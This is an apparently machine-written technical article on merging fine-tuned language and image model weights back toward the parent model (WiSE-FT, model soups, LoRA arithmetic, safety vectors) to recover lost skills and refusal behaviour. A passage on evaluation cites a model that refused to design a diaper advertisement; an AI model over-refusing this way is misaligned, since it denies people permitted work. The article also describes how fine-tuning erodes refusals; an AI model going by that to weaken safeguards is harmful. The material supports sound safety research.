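# Moving fine-tuned model weights back toward the parent model to restore lost capability or safety

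## Parents, derivatives and what fine-tuning loses

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might train a general language model on medical questions, while a software firm might train the same model on code. This is the standard way to make a specialised model, and it costs far less than building one from nothing. But a model that gets better at medicine can get worse at mathematics, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests can begin to fulfil them, sometimes even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. Mixing the fine-tuned model's weights (its internal numbers) with those of the model it came from is a crude repair that helps with both problems. That does not show that both have the same cause.

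### Weights and the line between two models

A neural network's weights are the internal numbers it uses, through multiplication and addition, to turn an input into an output. Even a small language model usually has a billion or more of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues define fine-tuning as training that starts from weights found by earlier training.

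The model at the start of a round of fine-tuning is the parent, and the model that comes out is the derivative. The parent may be a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Or it may be an aligned model, which has had further training to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Either way, parent and derivative have the same number of weights in the same positions, so one can subtract the first from the second. The difference is the update, Δ. (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call it a task vector.) The repair keeps only a share α of it:

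θ(α) = θ_parent + αΔ

θ stands for the full list of weights and α is the interpolation coefficient. The formula gives the parent at α = 0 and the derivative at α = 1. In a toy model with two weights, the parent might have (1.0, −2.0) and the derivative (1.4, −1.0), so the update is (0.4, 1.0). Keeping half of the update gives (1.2, −1.5), and keeping nine tenths gives (1.36, −1.1). Some papers write the same formula as a weighted average, (1 − α)θ_parent + αθ_derivative. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses this form and introduced the method for image models under the name WiSE-FT.

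The model's behaviour does not necessarily change in proportion to α, even though its weights do. A model with half the update may have nearly all of a new skill or hardly any of it, and the only way to know is to build it and test it.

### The same formula for LoRA

Many derivatives come from LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning due to Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves the parent's weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The derivative's weights are then W₀ + BA, so the update is simply BA, and subtracting BA gives the parent back. Interpolation means multiplying the product by α:

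W(α) = W₀ + αBA

A LoRA file stores the matrices B and A separately, and their product BA is the update. Someone who wants half the update may mistakenly halve both matrices, which leaves only a quarter of it. In general, scaling both by α multiplies the update by α², since (αB)(αA) = α²BA. For example, if B and A were the single numbers 2 and 3, the update would be 6, and halving both would give 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 instead of 3.

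To reverse the effect of a LoRA module (the case α = −1), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, negated only B, since negating both matrices leaves the update unchanged, as (−B)(−A) = BA. Averaging two LoRA modules raises a related problem. Averaging the Bs and the As separately introduces the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither module, so the result is not the average of the two updates.

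(LoRA has a constant of its own that also goes by α. It multiplies BA by α/r during training, where r is the rank, the shared inner dimension of B and A. It is part of the update and has nothing to do with interpolation.)

### Four operations on weights

Researchers use "merging" for several different things, and a result about one may not apply to another. Interpolation with the parent shrinks the whole fine-tuning update by a single factor. It needs only the two sets of weights, with no data or further training.

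A model soup averages several derivatives of one parent, for instance ones that differ in learning rate or random seed. The parent is not an ingredient, but it is there in the algebra. For k derivatives the average equals

θ_soup = θ_parent + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_k)/k

so a change that only one derivative made shrinks to 1/k of its size, while a change that they all made survives whole. A soup therefore also moves each derivative part of the way back, but selectively. It is of no use to someone who has just one derivative.

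Adding a safety vector is different in kind, because the correction comes from outside the parent–derivative pair. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, define the vector as the weights of an aligned model minus the weights of an unaligned counterpart, and add a multiple γ of it to the derivative:

θ_repaired = θ_derivative + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

Bhardwaj and colleagues made their unaligned counterpart by fine-tuning the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They did not use the model from before alignment because, they argued, alignment training usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference would contain both. The vector between the aligned model and their unaligned counterpart is the same whatever task the derivative learned. The repaired model therefore generally does not lie on the line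 between parent and derivative, and it keeps the task update.

Filtering keeps some parts of the update at full strength and deletes the rest. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) splits the update to each weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). It then deletes every component below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. Suppose the strengths are 10, 3, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The median is 1, so the filter keeps the first two components and deletes the other three. Interpolation at α = 0.5 would instead halve all five. The filter rests on the assumption that the few strong components carry the new task and the many weak ones are residue from noisy training steps. If a strong component caused the loss of a skill, the filter will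 not restore that skill.

The operations can also be combined. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, tried randomly deleting part of the task update and scaling up the rest before adding the safety vector.

### How researchers measure the two losses

Researchers usually measure capability by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way to check the answers. For example, an item in IFEval, a test of instruction-following, might require a reply of at least 400 words, and a program counts the words. Forgetting is a drop in such a score relative to the parent, whatever the cause. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, its medical accuracy rose but its accuracy on mathematical reasoning fell drastically. Of the 14 derivatives they made, 13 collapsed on at least one benchmark.

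Researchers measure safety by sending the model harmful requests and calculating the attack success rate, which is the percentage of those requests it fulfils. A judge, usually another model or a keyword search, scores the responses. For example, an aligned parent declines to explain how to set up a fake bank page that steals passwords. If the derivative explains it, that counts as one successful attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studies the typical case, in which an aligned model refuses far fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on data from one professional domain.

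A low attack success rate is not enough on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives the example of SafeLM, a model that declined to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two ways of strengthening refusal reached the same attack success rate, but one left over-refusal unchanged while the other raised it to 87% on a Llama model and 69% on a Mistral model. Strengthening refusal further made the models produce broken text, which can also lower the attack success rate without any refusal.

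### Which ancestor to move toward

Many derivatives have two ancestors that matter, a pretrained model and the aligned model that developers made from it. Write the alignment training as one update and the later fine-tuning as another, and the derivative's weights are

θ_derivative = θ_pretrained + Δ_alignment + Δ_task

Interpolating with the aligned parent multiplies only Δ_task by α, while interpolating with the pretrained ancestor multiplies the alignment change by α as well. The second therefore removes part of the alignment along with part of the task learning. Interpolation can restore refusal or weaken it, depending on which of these models is used.

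Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, moved derivatives toward their aligned parents. Attack success often fell to near the parent's level, and performance on the new task held up or improved. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, instead moved instruction-tuned models toward their pretrained ancestors to undo the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. This reduced the overconfidence and restored some knowledge. Halfway to the pretrained model, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, rose from 39.8% to 44.1%. But its safety score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, dropped from 86.4 to 58.2 when only a tenth of the update was removed (α = 0.9), and to 43.3 at the halfway point, almost the same as the pretrained model's 43.2. ToxiGen does not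 measure refusal, so these scores are evidence about a related safety trait.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested refusal on the line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to its chat version. Attack success was far lower at the aligned end. It also stayed low for some distance around the chat model when they used that model's own prompt format, so a small step toward the pretrained model did no measurable harm there. This differs from the sharp early drop on ToxiGen, but the two experiments used different models and different tests, so it is hard to say which explains the difference. In the Llama experiment, the pretrained model also tended to repeat its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the keyword scorer counted some of those repetitions as refusals, so the true gap between the two ends is probably wider than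 the measured one.

### What recovery can and cannot show

Farn and colleagues found both kinds of loss in the same derivatives. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and fulfilled more harmful requests. Mixing in the parent's weights reversed most of both changes. These results don't establish that the model lost instruction-following and refusal in the same way.

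That inference is weak because setting α = 0 returns the parent's own weights, which restores every trait of the parent, however fine-tuning removed it. Suppose fine-tuning had overwritten some stored steps of arithmetic and, separately, made the model less likely to treat a request as dangerous. Undoing the whole update would reverse both changes, even though they were unrelated. So the fact that two traits both recover somewhere on the way to α = 0 is very little evidence of how the model lost them.

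What carries information is how much returns at intermediate values of α, and at what cost to the new task. Two ratios express this:

recovery share = (repaired score − derivative score) / (parent score − derivative score)

task retention = (repaired task score − parent task score) / (derivative task score − parent task score)

If the parent scores 80 on mathematics, the derivative 60 and the repaired model 75, the recovery share is 75%. If the same three models score 50, 70 and 68 on the new task, task retention is 90%. Fully restoring the parent's weights gives a recovery share of 100% and a task retention of zero, so a recovery figure is nearly useless on its own. Abro and Tahir warn about this. In their comparison, the pruning method FAPM undid 86.9% of the damage on benchmarks that fine-tuning had hurt, but also wiped out the gains on benchmarks that fine-tuning had happened to improve.

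Abro and Tahir define retention as the repaired model's task score divided by the derivative's, without first subtracting the parent's score. By that measure, complete reversion in the example above would still score 50/70, or 71%, although it keeps none of the gain. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports recovering 94.2% of the lost general ability and keeping 92.0% of the fine-tuning gains across 19 pairs of parent and derivative. Its method does not change the weights, so its results are a baseline for interpolation to match.

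Moving the weights back sometimes removes almost none of the fine-tuned skill. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an image-and-text model fine-tuned to recognise bird species. At α = 0.5, its score on a separate bird benchmark rose from 71.6 to 82.3, and its score on the species it had trained on went from 91.1 to 91.5. A good part of the damage from this update could therefore be removed without losing the skill.

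Comparing two traits at the same intermediate α can show a difference that measurements at the two endpoints would miss. Instruction training gave Gemma-3-12B both its instruction-following and its ToxiGen safety score, and going back to the pretrained weights removes both. At α = 0.9, however, accuracy on IFEval had fallen only from 77.1% to 76.2%, a loss of less than 2% of the gain over the pretrained model's 19.4%, while about 65% of the gain on ToxiGen had gone. The IFEval figures come from spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models; Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report that straight lines give similar trade-offs between accuracy and calibration.

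A difference between the curves is limited evidence of separate causes, because part of a curve's steepness may come from the test. A safety judge typically gives a yes or no, so if many answers are near the boundary, a small change inside the model can flip many verdicts at once. Matching curves don't establish a common cause either, since separate changes can fade at the same rate.

Safety vectors partly avoid the problem at α = 0, because increasing γ does not generally restore the parent. If refusal returns, the rest of the fine-tuning update is still in place. But a strong enough push toward refusal might also compensate for a loss that had a different cause, so restoring refusal this way does not by itself show what fine-tuning changed.

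## Theory: why weights between two models can work better than either

Averaging the weights of two good models usually gives a bad one. A neural network multiplies its weights together layer after layer, and two networks can reach the same accuracy with weights that don't work when combined. A parent and its fine-tuned derivative are usually an exception. The theory has to explain why the models between them work at all and why some do better than either.

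### Low loss along a straight line

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the exception its name. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the error does not rise on the straight line between their weights. (A mode here is a low point of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.) Their measure is the barrier:

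barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two ends

They treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

Frankle and colleagues copied an image classifier, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and tested 30 mixtures of their weights. When they made the copies before any training, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network, even though both copies had started from identical weights. When they trained the network for long enough before copying it, the mixtures did about as well as the copies. The training needed before copying was 3% of the total for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks they repeated the test with full-length training after the split and got the same result.

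Fine-tuning begins long after that point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained image model twice and found no barrier between the two resulting models. They did find a clear barrier between two models trained from the same random weights.

The distance between the models is probably part of the reason. On clip-art images, the two derivatives were 178 units apart, and the two networks trained from random weights were 822 apart. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on a merged model's loss that gets tighter as the two models get closer. But on chest X-rays the distances differed much less, at 200 and 255.

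Another part of the explanation is the order of the neurons. Take a tiny network with two hidden neurons, where the first takes input x₁, the second takes x₂, and the output is the first minus the second. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it computes the same function. If we average the two networks' weights, each hidden neuron computes half of x₁ plus half of x₂. The output weights, +1 and −1, average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says researchers usually find linear connectivity in two settings, when the networks share their early training or when someone has reordered one network's neurons to match the other's. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so its neurons start in the same order as the parent's.

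Neyshabur and colleagues compared two derivatives with each other, though, and the repair mixes a derivative with its parent. The barrier formula is misleading for that pair, because the parent is often poor at the new task. If the parent's error is 40% and the derivative's is 10%, the formula gives a barrier of 15 points even when the error falls smoothly all the way. In the WiSE-FT paper, Wortsman and colleagues used a better criterion:

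accuracy at α ≥ (1 − α) × parent accuracy + α × derivative accuracy

Sending a random share α of the inputs to the derivative and the rest to the parent gives the right-hand side without mixing weights, so interpolation is only interesting if it does at least as well.

For language models the evidence is good but not uniform, and interpolation can fail after extensive further training even when the models share an ancestor. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. The loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily as the weights moved toward the pretrained model. Interpolation failed badly for the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which descend from the pretrained model through a long second round of pretraining. It raised the loss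 by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. At a rise of 7 nats, the model gives the correct next token about a thousandth of the probability it gave before.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that even ordinary fine-tuning of one pretrained model on language tasks can produce models in a few separate basins (regions of low loss). Linearly connected models often generalised to unfamiliar data in similar ways. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models which cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar, which roughly means that they compute their answers in different ways. The converse does not follow, so a low-loss linear path from parent to derivative does not prove that the two work alike.

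### When the loss is quadratic

Weights between the two models can keep most of the gain on the new task and remove most of the damage to an old skill because of how the losses curve. The absence of a barrier along the path doesn't guarantee this, since the new task could still lose as much as the old skill recovers. Suppose that keeping a fraction α of the update leaves the new task's loss a(1 − α)² above its minimum and does bα² of damage to an old skill. At α = 0.5, each is a quarter of its maximum, so keeping half of the update keeps 75% of the gain and removes 75% of the damage.

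| α | Gain kept | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% |

The sum of the two losses is lowest at α = a/(a + b), where it equals ab/(a + b). This is always below both the total at the parent, a, and the total at the derivative, b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the best model keeps three quarters of the update and has a total loss of 0.75, compared with 1 for the derivative and 3 for the parent.

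A squared relationship is a reasonable first guess because training tends to end near a low point, where the loss is almost flat and increases with the square of the distance moved. The guess can be wrong if the parent is not at a low point for the skill in question, for instance because its own training never aimed at that skill. Part of the damage then grows in direct proportion to α, so halving the update removes only half of that part.

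The percentages in the table do not depend on a or b. For the damage, b is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old skill's loss at the parent. The way fine-tuning caused the damage affects only H and Δ, and therefore b, which cancels out of the recovery share. That share is 1 − α² for any trait with this kind of curve, so we would expect mathematics and refusal to each recover by 75% at α = 0.5 even if fine-tuning damaged them in unrelated ways.

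### When the answer is yes or no

Tests of refusal usually record a verdict for each request, and a verdict can hide a gradual change. Suppose the model refuses a certain request whenever its margin (the score for refusing minus the score for complying) is above zero, and suppose the margin is

m(α) = 2 − 5α

The parent has a margin of 2 and refuses, while the derivative has a margin of −3 and complies. The interpolated model stops refusing when α exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.5 its margin is −0.5, so it has regained half of the lost margin but still complies, and counting refusals alone would show no improvement.

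The parent model refuses different prompts in a real test set by different margins. If five prompts have parent margins of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and each loses 5α, their refusals fail at α = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the refusal rate falls in five steps. With thousands of prompts, the steps blend into a curve, although each prompt still switches abruptly. If the parent margins follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the model refuses 84% of the prompts at α = 0.2, 50% at 0.4, 31% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.6.

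The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the refusal rate drops from 98% at α = 0.2 to 2% at α = 0.6, even though fine-tuning has changed every margin by the same amount as before. A flat stretch near the aligned model, like the "safety basin" that Peng and colleagues describe, would appear if nearly all of the prompts started with a large margin.

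None of this is special to refusal. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when the correct option has the highest score, so accuracy in mathematics has thresholds too. (Models that sample their answers can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and there is a separate account of that in terms of bias and variance.)

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

The margin in the example moves in a straight line, which was an assumption. There is an argument for it when the update is small. To first order, a model's output f changes in proportion to the change in its weights:

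f(θ_parent + αΔ) ≈ f(θ_parent) + α∇f·Δ

Here ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Setting α = 1 gives the derivative's output, so ∇f·Δ is approximately the difference between the derivative's output and the parent's. Substituting this back gives

f(θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ_parent) + αf(θ_derivative)

Mixing the weights of two models has roughly the same effect as running both and mixing their outputs, but requires running only one model. Wortsman and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent when the output is exactly linear in the weights along the path between the models, as it is when fine-tuning changes only the last layer of a classifier. *Rewarded soups* (2023), a method for mixing models trained on different rewards, uses the same argument for models whose weights stay close together.

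Mixing two models' outputs is an old way to improve accuracy, and the mixture can beat both models. Suppose that on an old question the parent scores the right answer 4 points above the best wrong one, while the derivative scores it 2 points below. On a new question, the parent scores the right answer 1 point below the best wrong one, while the derivative scores it 5 points above. Each model gets one question right. An equal mixture scores the right answer 1 point above on the old question and 2 points above on the new one, so it gets both right.

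This works because each model is more confident where it is right. Wortsman and colleagues found that pattern in image classifiers whose last layer they had fine-tuned. The derivative had larger margins on the kind of images it had trained on, and the parent had larger margins on most unfamiliar kinds. In the refusal example, the derivative is wrong but more confident. It favors complying by 3 points, while the parent favors refusing by only 2, so the equal mixture complies. On this account, whether interpolation restores a behavior depends on how confident the derivative is in its wrong answer.

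The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update's size. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights, a parent with weights (1, 1) outputs 1 and a fine-tuned model with weights (2, 2) outputs 4. The average of these outputs is 2.5, but the averaged weights (1.5, 1.5) give 2.25, an error of 0.25. If the update is twice as large, so that the fine-tuned model has weights (3, 3), the average output is 5 and the averaged weights (2, 2) give 4. The error is then 1, four times as large.

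For *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues worked out what the difference does to the loss:

loss from mixed weights − loss from mixed outputs ≈ ½α(1 − α)(V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the line. V measures how much the two models' outputs differ, with differences counting more when the mixed model is unsure. If the loss curves upward, C is positive and favours mixing the weights. V always favours mixing the outputs, but it is small if the two models agree or the mixed model is confident. The formula tracked the measured differences well once models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, were excluded. Those models end up far from the parent, where a first-order argument need not hold. Barriers also appeared mainly at high learning rates.

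Interpolation can still work where the linear approximation is poor. Ilharco and colleagues point to earlier findings that performance on the new task keeps rising along the line from parent to derivative, though not necessarily at a constant rate, while accuracy on unrelated tasks can stay the same.

### Feature diversity and error bounds

The first-order argument doesn't explain why the parent and the derivative would make different mistakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, suggest that the two models use different features, meaning properties of the input that help predict the answer. To recognise a dog, for example, one model might use the animal's shape and the other the texture of its coat. RLHF is training on human preferences, and the alignment tax is the ability a model loses during it. Here the derivative is the more aligned model, and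 the repair moves its weights back toward the parent to recover older skills.

Their theory covers two classifiers. Each uses n features, of which nₒ are common to both, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two tasks have the same set of possible answers, each model's accuracy is an increasing function of (1 − p)√n. For the equal average of the two models, the same function applies to

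(1 − p)√2·n/√(n + nₒ)

This is equivalent to having 2n²/(n + nₒ) features instead of n. With n = 20 and no overlap, the average does as well as a model with 40 features. With 10 in common, it does as well as one with about 27, and with all 20 in common there is no improvement. More features help because they are less likely to all fail at once. If the tasks have no possible answers in common, averaging adds nothing to either model's accuracy on its own task.

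The proof needs strong assumptions. The model is a single linear layer on top of selected features, the features are orthogonal (they do not overlap or interfere), each is only weakly informative, and the noise is small. Both models use the same number of features, and the proof covers only α = 0.5. A bigger problem is that averaging never reduces performance in this theory. The average is at least as good as each model on its own task when the tasks are similar, and exactly as good when they are unrelated. But in their own experiments, Lin and colleagues found that averaging with the parent generally lost some of the reward gained from RLHF. The theory may explain why weights between the two models sometimes work better than either, but it cannot explain this trade-off.

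They tested one consequence of this theory on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 26 layers. If tasks mostly share basic features, such as good representations of words, and those features are in the early layers, averaging the early layers should help most. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 did improve both the reward and the older skills, while averaging the middle or final layers gave different trade-offs. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the experiment did not measure which features the models shared. Neyshabur and colleagues found that in image models, the early layers change less during fine-tuning and tolerate changes better. That could explain why averaging early layers does little harm, but not why it improved both the reward and the older skills.

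In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the error of a weighted average of several models, each fine-tuned from the same parent on its own task. One part of the limit is optimisation error, which is how far the merged model falls short of the best fit to the training data. The other is the generalisation gap, the difference in error between training data and new data. They bound this gap through stability, which is how much the merged weights would change if one training example were replaced. The stability term grows with the number of fine-tuning steps and with the square of the learning rate, and it shrinks with more data. More steps reduce the optimisation error at first, so there should be a best length of training, after which further steps make the models merge worse. The limit also rises with heterogeneity,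 which is how strongly the tasks pull the weights in different directions.

Both theories imply that models merge better when their tasks are similar. Lin and colleagues' theory adds variety in the features as a factor, while the other factors in Li and colleagues' theory are mostly training settings. Li and colleagues also assume less about the network, since their theory needs no particular architecture. However, they assume that the loss is smooth and that a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal loss, which is hard to check in a large model. Lowering the upper bound on the error also does not necessarily lower the error itself.

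Li and colleagues merged image models across 20 tasks, using between 1,000 and 4,000 fine-tuning steps. Depending on the network, the loss either rose or fell steadily as the steps increased. They explain this by saying that the best number of steps differs between networks. That is possible, but their theory allows the loss to rise, fall or change direction partway, so these results are only weak evidence for it.

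The theorem also does not quite cover moving weights back toward the parent, because one of its terms divides by the number of fine-tuning steps of each model in the mixture, which is zero for the parent. The idea of stability still applies, since replacing one fine-tuning example changes the interpolated weights by only α times as much as it changes the fine-tuned model's weights.

### Predictions for capability and safety curves

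Linear mode connectivity predicts only that neither curve dips in the middle. The Qwen coding and mathematics models are evidence against this, since they show that an intermediate model can do worse than both ends. Even if the loss on ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles stays low along the path, refusal could still fail.

The quadratic account predicts that moving from α = 1 to α = 0.9 will undo 19% of the damage to every trait and give up 1% of the gain, provided both are measured as losses rather than pass/fail results. If mathematics and refusal recovered by clearly different percentages on this measure, the account would be wrong for at least one of them. In the Gemma results of Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, instruction-following roughly fits the prediction at α = 0.9, but the much larger drop on ToxiGen does not. Thresholds might explain the mismatch, because these results are benchmark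 scores rather than losses.

With thresholds and the first-order approximation together, one can make a prediction for each prompt. If the parent's margin is m_p and the derivative's is m_d, the answer should switch at

α = m_p/(m_p − m_d)

which is 2/5 in the refusal example. A researcher can calculate this from the two ends before building any model in between. If most prompts switched somewhere else, the approximation would be failing. The same formula applies to refusals and to answers in mathematics, so a safety curve that falls earlier than a capability curve may reflect nothing more than smaller margins. A better comparison would match harmful requests and mathematics questions that have the same margins at both ends. If the refusals still came back at a different α, margins at the ends could not be the reason. (In practice a refusal runs over many words, and a margin measured on the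 first few is only a stand-in.)

The feature diversity theory predicts that some intermediate model will score higher than both the parent and the derivative, mainly on skills that share features with the new task. For this to happen with refusal, the derivative would need to have learned new features that also help it recognise harmful requests. That seems unlikely after fine-tuning on, say, medical questions, so an intermediate model that was safer than both would be a surprise there. It would count against the theory if intermediate models gained just as much when the parent and derivative used the same features.

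The bound of Li and colleagues applies to both capability and safety. If a derivative is trained for longer, or at a higher learning rate, merging it with its parent should eventually give worse results on both. If derivatives trained ten times as long on the same data recovered just as much at the same task retention, the bound would be of little use for predicting the effects of moving weights back toward the parent.

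## Experiments on image models: WiSE-FT and model soups

Interpolation with the parent began as a way to repair fine-tuned image classifiers. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, can classify images without labelled examples. It compares a picture with captions like "a photo of a lemon" and picks the best match. Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled photographs makes it better at classifying similar photographs, but often worse at recognising the same objects in drawings or unusual settings. Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT to restore the lost accuracy while keeping the improvement from fine-tuning.

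### Halfway back to CLIP

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested mixtures of the parent's and derivative's weights in steps of 0.05. ImageNet's own test images measured performance on the target task. Five other "shifted" test sets showed the same kinds of object under different conditions: new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, renditions such as paintings and sculptures, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older classifier had misclassified. A drop on these sets counts as forgetting. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

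| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| 1 (derivative) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.7 on the shifted sets. Removing a fifth of the update brought average accuracy on the shifted sets back to the parent's level and slightly raised ImageNet accuracy. The halfway model outperformed both the parent and the fine-tuned model on both measures, with a recovery share of 177%.

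The quadratic account predicts less recovery than this. Its predicted recovery share at α = 0.9 is 19%, while the measured share is 55%, and its prediction never exceeds 100%. Thresholds might explain why recovery comes early, but they can't explain why a mixture scores above the parent if fine-tuning only did damage. Fine-tuning on photographs must also have taught the model something useful about the shifted images. This is clear on the re-collected ImageNet, where the derivative itself improved, from 70.5% to 76.8%. On sketches, the derivative fell from 60.9% to 57.9%, yet the halfway model scored 64.7%. The derivative's score can combine a gain with a larger loss, and interpolation may remove more of the loss than of the gain.

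Six further shifts gave the same picture. The halfway model beat the derivative by between 1.7 and 23.2 points on the shifted data and lost at most 0.3 points on the target. The largest gain came from a test of whether a classifier gives consistent answers across neighbouring video frames. The parent scored 95.8%, the derivative 66.5% and the halfway model 89.7%. (In that experiment the researchers had fine-tuned only the last layer, so mixing weights was the same as mixing outputs.)

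Interpolation also improved accuracy on the target, which is surprising because fine-tuning is meant to maximize that accuracy. On seven datasets, including ones of car models, textures and food, the halfway model was 0.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than the derivative.

### Choosing α

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 as a default for anyone with no better information. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, the best α improved the average of target and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 points over this default. They picked that best α from the test scores, so a user without those scores would gain even less by searching. But trying several values takes little compute because none of them requires retraining.

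The default of α = 0.5 is riskier for other models. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP but trained on different data, it raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 75.0% to 78.4% but cut ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%. A model pretrained on Google's JFT collection of images lost 2.5 points on ImageNet at α = 0.5. At α = 0.8 it stayed within 0.2 points of the derivative and still gained 2.2 points on the shifted sets. I don't think the size of the fine-tuning gain alone can explain why these models lost accuracy at α = 0.5. Both gained about 12 points from fine-tuning, but a smaller CLIP model gained 13 and lost nothing at the same setting.

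The best mixture also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. In experiments on the last layer only, the best mixtures were nearer the parent with one example per category and nearer the derivative with many.

Target accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten. Wortsman and colleagues trained the smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, one ten times the other. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, while accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who tuned the training on ImageNet alone could easily choose the model that did worse on shifted data. Lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty for moving away from the parent all reduced the forgetting, but none gave a better trade-off than interpolating afterwards.

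Only another kind of weight averaging came close. An exponential moving average is a running mean of the weights during training, in which recent steps count most:

μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t

Here θ_t is the model after step t, and β, just below 1, sets how slowly the influence of earlier weights fades from the average. If the average starts from the parent's weights, they still make up a share βᵀ of it after T steps. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, that share is about 37%. The result is identical to taking a moving average that excludes the parent and then interpolating between the parent and that average with α = 1 − βᵀ, or 0.63 here. Accordingly, changing β moved the model along nearly the same curve as changing α. A moving average that excludes the parent also improved both target and shifted accuracy, and interpolating that average with the parent added further robustness. Interpolation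 works on a finished model, whereas a moving average has to be set up before training.

### Uniform and greedy soups

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and throw the rest away. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions instead. A uniform soup is the plain average of all of them. One bad model can spoil it, so they preferred a greedy soup:

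1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average in the next model and measure again. Keep it if accuracy does not fall, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

The greedy soup can't be worse than the best single model on the held-out images, which were about 2% of ImageNet's training set. It could still be worse on new images.

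"Model soups" fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times, varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. The greedy soup included five of these models.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Average of all the models' outputs | 81.2 | 50.8 |

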